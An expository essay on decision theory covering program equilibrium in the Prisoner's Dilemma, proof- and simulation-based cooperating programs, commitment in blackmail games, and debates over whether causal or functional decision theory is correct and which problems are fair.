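A selfish opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma ignores what he reads about the agent because nothing he does affects the agent's act. This changes if the agent can read him too. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player submits a program that chooses for him and can read the text of the other player's program. Tennenholtz takes the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can compare with other files.

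The one-line program he proposes for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other text, the comparison fails and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so he loses at least 1. The same is true for the other player, so neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

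A causal decision theorist can approve of every step, because the choice of which program to submit affects what the opponent's program reads and therefore what it does. The exact-copy program also seems unlikely to do worse than plain defection, since it gets 2 instead of 1 against its copy and defects against anything else, just as plain defection does. It would lose only if the opponent's program treated plain defectors better than other defectors, or would have cooperated with a more flexible program.

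Suppose the agent first installs the exact-copy program where its opponent can see it, and the opponent then decides what program to run. A selfish opponent who follows CDT gets 2 by running a copy and at most 1 by running anything else, so he runs a copy. The agent then gets 2 instead of the 1 it got before. If it had visibly committed to cooperating with everyone, it would have got 0 against this opponent. The gain requires that the opponent can change his program and that the agent can read the new one. Against a selfish opponent who can't change, the exact-copy program defects and the agent still gets 1.

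Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the game of programs. If each player expects the other to submit "always defect", neither gains by submitting something else. Tennenholtz also proves that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as he could secure if all the others tried to minimize his payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. Two players could therefore both submit a program under which the first always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 0.6. The first player expects 1.2 and the second 2.4. If the first submits a different program to try to get more, both defect and he gets 1.

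### Programs that need not match

Exact matching is fragile. Two programmers who want to cooperate will fail if one adds a space or a comment, unless their programs ignore such differences. Several later proposals let programs cooperate with others written differently.

Simulation is the most direct method, but two programs that each simulate the other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with an element of chance. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and does the same. Against a copy, the chain of simulations ends sooner or later in an outright cooperation, which every level above then repeats. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, this program cooperates with probability ε + (1 - ε)p, and the opponent expects

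1 + 2ε + (1 - 2ε)p.

For any ε below 1/2, this increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, whatever its code. The drawback is that the program occasionally cooperates with a defector.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a later proof-based program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without proof that the opponent will too.

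Critch and others showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy needs a proof about the other. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S has a proof that the copies can find, each finds it and cooperates, so S is true. The proof system can prove that conditional, and a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb.

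These methods help only if the programs can analyse one another. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Glass replaces the code with short plain-language documents. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with another or takes it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides by applying the dictator's. Each of nine strategies met every other, and itself, in both roles. The strategy that shared with anyone who would share with it scored highest, receiving a share from eight of the nine dictators. The strategy that always shared came eighth, with a share from five. Last was the strategy that always took everything, which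 received a share only from the unconditional sharer. Each extra unit of money was worth less to a player than the one before, so with a sum of 60, receiving a share raised a player's utility about five times as much as giving one lowered it.

The ranking depends on which strategies were included. Seven of the nine strategies Glass wrote were conditional, so most of the field was ready to reward conditional cooperation. The conditional strategies also differed in whom they would share with. One refused to share with anyone who subsidised exploiters, so it took from the unconditional sharer. Another took from any strategy that would take from an unconditional sharer. These two took from each other. An agent deciding what to become may therefore find that different cooperative predictors reward different behaviour.

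More importantly, the documents in this tournament are the strategies, so a player can't publish one strategy and act on another, although the language model may misread a document. Real agents often can, and a generous-sounding document would then be as easy to copy as a handshake. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games where the strategies are still executable programs that take an opponent's source code as input.

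Duclaux and colleagues study programs that see only part of each other. Each program receives a probability distribution over what its opponent might be running. At the extremes, the game is Tennenholtz's if the distribution identifies the opponent exactly, and the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if the distribution is the same for every opponent. They contrast this with an earlier model by Oesterheld and others in which a program sees only one number measuring how similar its opponent is to itself. In their own experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation. It also increased cooperation in simulations where more successful programs displaced others.

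Whether a program can distinguish cooperators from defectors matters more than how much it can observe about them. Suppose two programs can detect only which company made the other, and one company makes both conditional cooperators and defectors. A player who replaces that company's conditional cooperator with its defector gains 1 against anyone who cooperates with the company's products, because the other program can't detect the switch. A similarity score has the same weakness if a small edit can turn a cooperator into a defector.

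### When both sides commit themselves

Tennenholtz's theorem also covers blackmail. The victim can limit his loss to 1 by paying, and the blackmailer can guarantee herself 0 by not threatening him. Both do at least this well whether she leaves him alone or he pays, so the theorem allows both outcomes. Letting each side read the other's program therefore doesn't determine whether the blackmail succeeds.

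A victim who changes himself so that he would refuse blackmail relies on the blackmailer to notice and give up. But the blackmailer might change too, by committing to threaten him whatever she predicts he will do, and to expose him if he refuses.

| | Victim pays if threatened | Victim has bound himself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only those who will pay | Victim -1, blackmailer 1 | Victim 0, blackmailer 0 |
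| Blackmailer has bound herself to threaten regardless | Victim -1, blackmailer 1 | Victim -9, blackmailer -4 |

If the victim commits to refusing first and she sees it, she does best to leave him alone, but he does best to pay if he sees that she has already committed to threatening him. If neither sees the other's commitment in time, each carries out a plan that made sense only if the other gave way, so she threatens, he refuses, and he gets -9.

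Let x be the probability that the blackmailer has already bound herself, or will do so whatever the victim does. If the victim binds himself to refuse, his expected payoff is -9x. If he remains a payer, he gets -1, so binding is better only if x is below 1/9. In a one-sided version of blackmail, the victim could calculate his gain from the blackmailer's accuracy alone, but here even a blackmailer who predicts him perfectly may be unable to act on her prediction.

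The blackmailer has less to gain from committing than her victim does. Her commitment gains her nothing against someone who would pay anyway, and loses her 4 against someone already bound to refuse. It helps only against victims who would otherwise have become refusers, but who see it before they decide and pay because of it. If these victims make up a share z of the total and those already bound to refuse make up a share y, she gains z - 4y on average by committing. She should therefore commit only if the first group is more than four times as large as the second.

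On both calculations, a person gains by committing early, because a commitment works on people who haven't yet made theirs. The commitment must also be visible, since a victim who commits in secret takes on all of the risk without deterring anyone. But someone who rushes to commit first will know less about whom he is going to meet, so he is more likely to commit against someone who has already committed.

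The victim might try to avoid the collision by looking before he binds himself, and paying if the blackmailer has already committed herself. But a blackmailer who foresees this policy has a reason to commit herself early. Let k be the share of blackmailers who would bind themselves only if they expected the victim to look and give way, and let x now be the share who bind themselves regardless. A victim who looks first loses 1 to a blackmailer from either group, so he expects -(k + x). One who refuses without looking deters the first group but loses 9 to a blackmailer from the second, so he expects -9x. Refusing without looking is better only if k is more than 8x and the blackmailers can read his policy before they commit themselves. If they committed themselves long ago, he should look, according to CDT.

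A collision does much less harm in the other games. Suppose an agent binds itself to repay 51% of the time and meets a first mover who has bound himself to trust only those who always repay. The first mover withholds his trust and each gets 1, the same as the agent would have got without changing. If two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program demanding the better share, both defect and get 1, which is also no worse than before. They do lose the 2 each that an even bargain would have brought, so an agent that moves first without knowing what the other side has committed to has good reason to ask for no more than an even bargain. A blackmail victim can't moderate his demand in this way, because he must either refuse or give in. If he binds himself to refuse and has misjudged the blackmailer, he ends up 8 worse off than if he hadn't changed.

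## Whether a profitable change shows that causal decision theory is wrong

A causal decision theorist that becomes a repayer or a refuser before others predict its type can do better by the standards of its original values. Critics take this as evidence against causal decision theory (CDT), because they think a correct theory of rational choice wouldn't imply that its followers should abandon it. Defenders reply that an agent can sometimes benefit from becoming irrational, and that CDT is right to recommend the change in those cases.

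### Rewards for irrationality

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem far richer than two-boxers, so they ask causal decision theorists, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis (1981) agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writing that when the two-boxers made their choice, "there were no millions to be had". He used the word "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

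Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that a causal decision theorist can consistently call one-boxing irrational. A follower of evidential decision theory will say that an act which predictably brings such a reward is the rational one. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that the predictor rewards people because it expects them to take one box, not because they are irrational. Greene thinks a causal decision theorist should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

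Gibbard and Harper also pointed out that evidential decision theorists can end up poor. If both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theory recommends taking both, whatever the agent sees, so its followers usually get $1,000 too. Agents who follow a rule of taking only the first box, even when they can see it is empty, usually get $1,000,000.

Meacham describes another case, due to Frank Arntzenius, in which causal decision theorists do better than evidential ones. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction, backs the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. An evidential decision theorist reasons that she will win more or lose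 less by betting on the Red Sox, whichever prediction she hears. She backs them every time and expects to finish $7 behind.

In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a character called Erica would compare only people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred ended up richer than Erica, but she doesn't think this shows that she was irrational, because he knew that his box held the million and she knew that hers was empty. She thinks her own wealth shows that Chloe was irrational, because she and Chloe had the same evidence. A causal decision theorist can reply that Erica and Chloe were in different situations, because the predictor had filled only one of their boxes.

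### Becoming irrational on purpose

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man who gains by making himself irrational. A robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Opening it probably wouldn't save them, because the robber would want to leave no witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then tells the robber that he loves his children and so wants them killed. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee before the police arrive. Parfit holds that taking the drug was rational, although what the man does under its influence is irrational.

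Carlsmith imagines a predictor who pays millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring that belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. He concludes that an incentive to change a belief or a decision theory doesn't by itself show that the original was mistaken.

The comparison with belief can be challenged. Whether Paris is in Ohio doesn't depend on what anyone gains by believing it, but the point of a decision theory is to help agents get what they want. Greene argues that among agents with accurate beliefs and the same goals, abilities and luck, the most rational should tend to do best, and that it is odd to treat rationality as another handicap. A defender of CDT can answer that a theory helps agents by identifying the best available act, which is to take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

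Greene traces the disagreement to a choice between two experiments. One varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, and everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. The other varies the agent's decision theory early enough to influence the predictor. Agents whose theory recommends one box then get about $1,000,000, and the others get about $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene thinks the second is the better test of rationality, but an agent that can rewrite itself can use the second to decide what to become before the prediction and the first to work out what its act will achieve afterwards. Greene says that if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the second experiment can test only whatever produced the agent.

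Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use an agent's willingness to change to argue against two-boxing. They are answering James Joyce, a defender of CDT who compared one-boxing to giving up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion, just as taking only one box doesn't put money in it.

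Suppose a causal decision theorist could bind herself, before the prediction, to take one box, and could bind herself, before the cancer spreads, not to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing a 2004 paper by Simon Burgess, say that she would eagerly accept the first offer and refuse the second. Binding herself to take one box makes her more likely to get the million, but binding herself not to smoke has no effect on her chance of cancer. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to what she should do.

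A causal decision theorist can reply that only the bindings differ in their effects. Once the predictor has gone, taking one box doesn't change the money in the boxes, just as giving up smoking doesn't change the lesion. She can therefore accept the first offer and still defend two-boxing.

### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Gauthier held that a decision-making disposition is rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect at least as much utility from its choices as it could with any other disposition. He inferred that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On his view, an agent in the trust game is rational to repay even once it has the money, because its disposition to repay led the first mover to trust it.

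The standard objection is that the inference fails, and Parfit's robber provides a counterexample. The father is rational to become someone who asks an armed man to shoot his children, but this doesn't make the request rational. A supporter of Gauthier might reply that the drugged father no longer makes decisions, but a blackmail victim who has resolved to refuse may be thinking clearly when a threat arrives by mistake, and by refusing he loses 9 when he could have lost 1. Parfit returned to the argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) because his earlier criticism hadn't convinced Gauthier. He notes Gauthier's concession that acting morally may be worse for us and that we may know this when we act.

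According to Greene, Gauthier retreated in 1993 to the view that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never committed itself to the plan. Repaying passes this test, because the agent gets 2 and would have got 1 without the commitment. Refusing a blackmailer who has made the threat anyway fails it, because the victim gets -9 and would have got -1 without the commitment. An agent known to follow this view could therefore win trust but couldn't deter blackmail.

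The original inference also does not specify when to evaluate the disposition. Greene restates the inference as a rule that an agent should perform an act now if, at some earlier time, it would have been best to follow a plan that included the act. In Newcomb's problem, the rule favours taking one box only if that earlier time came before the prediction.

Edward McClennen proposed evaluating plans from the time when the agent resolves to follow one. An agent that first hears of the problem after the prediction would then have no reason to take one box. Meacham's cohesive decision theory instead evaluates plans using the agent's initial beliefs, which might be the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence. Greene points out that an agent with no evidence wouldn't know the date. If it judged plans by their causal effects and the predictor was almost perfect, it would choose the one-box plan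 only if it thought the chance that the prediction was still to come was more than about 1 in 1,000. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate that chance.

### Theories that recommend themselves

Instead of relying on Gauthier's inference, a critic can argue that a sound theory should recommend itself. Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a theory to that choice and check whether the theory recommends itself.

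Meacham makes this test more precise. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem. Given an agent's beliefs and values, a theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

Meacham doesn't expect a theory to pass the test for every agent. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has landed heads but will forget this before betting on it. A theory may then rank the strategy of betting on heads above its later recommendation, simply because the agent will have less information later. Meacham also leaves aside agents who expect their values to change or expect to depart from the theory.

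CDT still fails the test. Suppose Eve values the whole of Satan's apple at 1 and expulsion from Eden at -10. If she follows CDT, she takes every piece and ends up with -9. She would get almost 1 if she stopped after 100 pieces. CDT therefore ranks a rule that stops there above itself, even though the case has no predictor. Evidential decision theory fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where it ranks a rule that always takes one box above its own advice.

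Meacham counts such failures as an initial reason to look for another theory. A defender of CDT can reply that choosing a whole strategy and choosing a single act are different decisions, with different options and effects. Eve's strategy determines how many pieces she takes, but her choice about each piece affects only that piece.

Nor does CDT's failure show that FDT is correct, since CDT would replace itself with Son-of-CDT instead.

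### What functional decision theory tells an agent to do

Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a theory that does as well as its rivals, or better, without any need to bind oneself. They write CDT as

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x),

and FDT as

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P is the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and E(V) is the expected utility of the outcome. G is a graph showing which variables depend on which. The operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged.

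A CDT agent evaluates an option by setting its physical act in a graph that contains only causal links. An FDT agent instead sets the output of its decision procedure, in a graph that also contains logical links. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even if they have no causal contact. When an FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs "one box", it also supposes that the predictor forecast one box.

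A CDT agent updates its probabilities on what it observes, while an FDT agent uses the observation only to select which output to set. This is why an FDT agent may refuse blackmail even after receiving the threat. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a victim can pay $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 in damage. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, but also threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse because she mistakes them for payers. An FDT agent that has received the threat compares the $1,000 it loses as a payer with the average loss of $900 as a refuser. It therefore refuses, even though it will now lose $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistook more than 0.1% of refusers for payers, the agent would pay.

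Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent wouldn't want to switch to CDT for just long enough to pay, because it would suppose that a procedure willing to switch would attract more threats. They claim that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in this way in problems they call fair.

Schwarz doubts that FDT's suppositions are well defined. If the procedure in fact outputs "refuse", the statement that it outputs "pay" is mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. The agent could therefore infer that paying would lead to any outcome. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent already has the right graph, and leave open how to construct it.

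### Which problems are fair

FDT can recommend its own replacement too. Suppose an inspector will read an agent's code tomorrow and pay the agent $1,000 if it doesn't run FDT. If an FDT agent can rewrite itself today and expects to lose less than $1,000 elsewhere by doing so, it should switch to another procedure. One could construct a similar case against any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every setting, so the self-recommendation argument needs some restriction to count against CDT in particular.

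Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim about FDT to what they informally call "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair on this definition because the predictor responds only to which boxes it expects the agent to take. The inspector's offer is unfair, and so is Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon responds to what the agent would do in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

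Schwarz objects that the answer turns on what "depends" means.

| Meaning of "depends" | Is Newcomb's problem fair? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The act is evidence about the outcome | Yes | Evidential decision theory often does better than FDT |
| The act causally affects the outcome | No, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box | One-boxers' wealth doesn't count against CDT |
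| The outcome varies with the output of the decision procedure | Yes | FDT agents do better over the long run in many such problems |

Only the last meaning gives FDT the advantage its supporters claim, and Schwarz considers it tailored to FDT. He accepts that FDT agents might earn more over the long run in many problems that are fair in this sense, but says that nobody has an independent definition on which FDT always does at least as well as its rivals. This is a serious objection to using fairness as a neutral test, because CDT and FDT disagree precisely about whether an agent should count a past prediction as depending on its present choice.

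Yudkowsky and Soares raise another difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends on behaviour, but the original FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares find this intuitively unfair to the FDT agent and suggest giving a CDT agent the corresponding task of acting differently from a copy of itself. But they don't know a general way to find the corresponding problem for each theory.

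Greene's proposal is less restrictive. He excludes problems in which the reward or punishment essentially refers to the agent's decision theory. His analogy is a trial in which someone poisons all the patients taking a flu treatment and nobody in the placebo group. The placebo group would then do better, but we would learn nothing about how well the treatment works. Greene's test rules out the inspector and allows Newcomb's problem without settling what depends on what. It also allows Newcomb's Revenge, in which a committed one-boxer does worse than a two-boxer, so it can't guarantee that one theory always does best. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem his conditions allow.

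Yudkowsky and Soares defend the distinction between acts and procedures by saying that claiming agents have no say in their procedure is very different from claiming they have no say in their acts. But an agent that can rewrite itself before the inspector arrives does have a say in its procedure, so by this reasoning the inspector's offer is fair to it. Newcomb's problem may be unfair to an agent that can change only after the prediction, at least by CDT's standard.

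In the comments on his post, Schwarz suggests comparing how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. Suppose there are two transparent boxes. If one of them contains $1,000,000, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. If that box is empty, the two-boxer gets $1,000 and the one-boxer gets nothing. On this test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. But the test favours CDT because it fixes the agent's situation before comparing what the agent might do. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is more adequate than a comparison of average success.

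As in Upsilon's case, fairness doesn't matter to an agent that only wants to know whether to change. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* distinguishes the search for the ideal decision theory from the question of which theory to program into an artificial agent. A designer can ignore a problem that the agent won't face, but a theory of ideal rationality still has to give the right answer to it. An agent redesigning itself is in the designer's position, so it should ignore fair problems that it will never face and consider unfair problems that it will face.

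### FDT as an account of commitment

A recent essay on an online forum suggests that CDT and FDT answer different questions. It takes decision theory to be about which choices are rational, and FDT and similar theories to be about which commitments an agent would have done well to make. The essay recommends making one general commitment as soon as possible, which is to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. For example, a driver might rescue a man from the desert only because he predicts that the man will pay him when they reach the city. A man who has made the general commitment will pay, even though he agrees that keeping his money would now be more rational.

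The essay applies this idea to a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. A man who is alone in the universe must take one of two boxes. If he takes the right-hand box, it will cover his living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box holds a bomb that he can see, and he will burn to death if he takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it expected him to take the right-hand box. If it had expected him to take the left-hand one, it would have left that box empty. Its predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

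Under FDT, the man should take the left-hand box if avoiding the cleaning is worth a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. If he had accepted that risk in advance, he could sensibly have committed himself to taking the left-hand box, because the predictor would almost certainly have left it empty. It is much harder to believe that taking the box is rational once he can see the bomb. On this proposal, a causal decision theorist can approve of the commitment without approving of the act, as Parfit approves of taking the drug.

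The essay claims that this proposal gives the same practical recommendations as FDT, but a causal decision theorist would endorse only a narrower commitment, with an exception for predictions based on readings taken before the commitment. The author replies that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this exception to matter. That is plausible for most people, but less so for a program whose original code a blackmailer already has. The author also doubts that the proposal ultimately succeeds, and thinks the usual defence of FDT is closer to the truth.

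The two accounts also differ about a man who reaches the boxes without having made the commitment. According to FDT, he should still take the box with the bomb. If the reason for taking it is loyalty to a commitment, he lacks that reason and can take the right-hand box.
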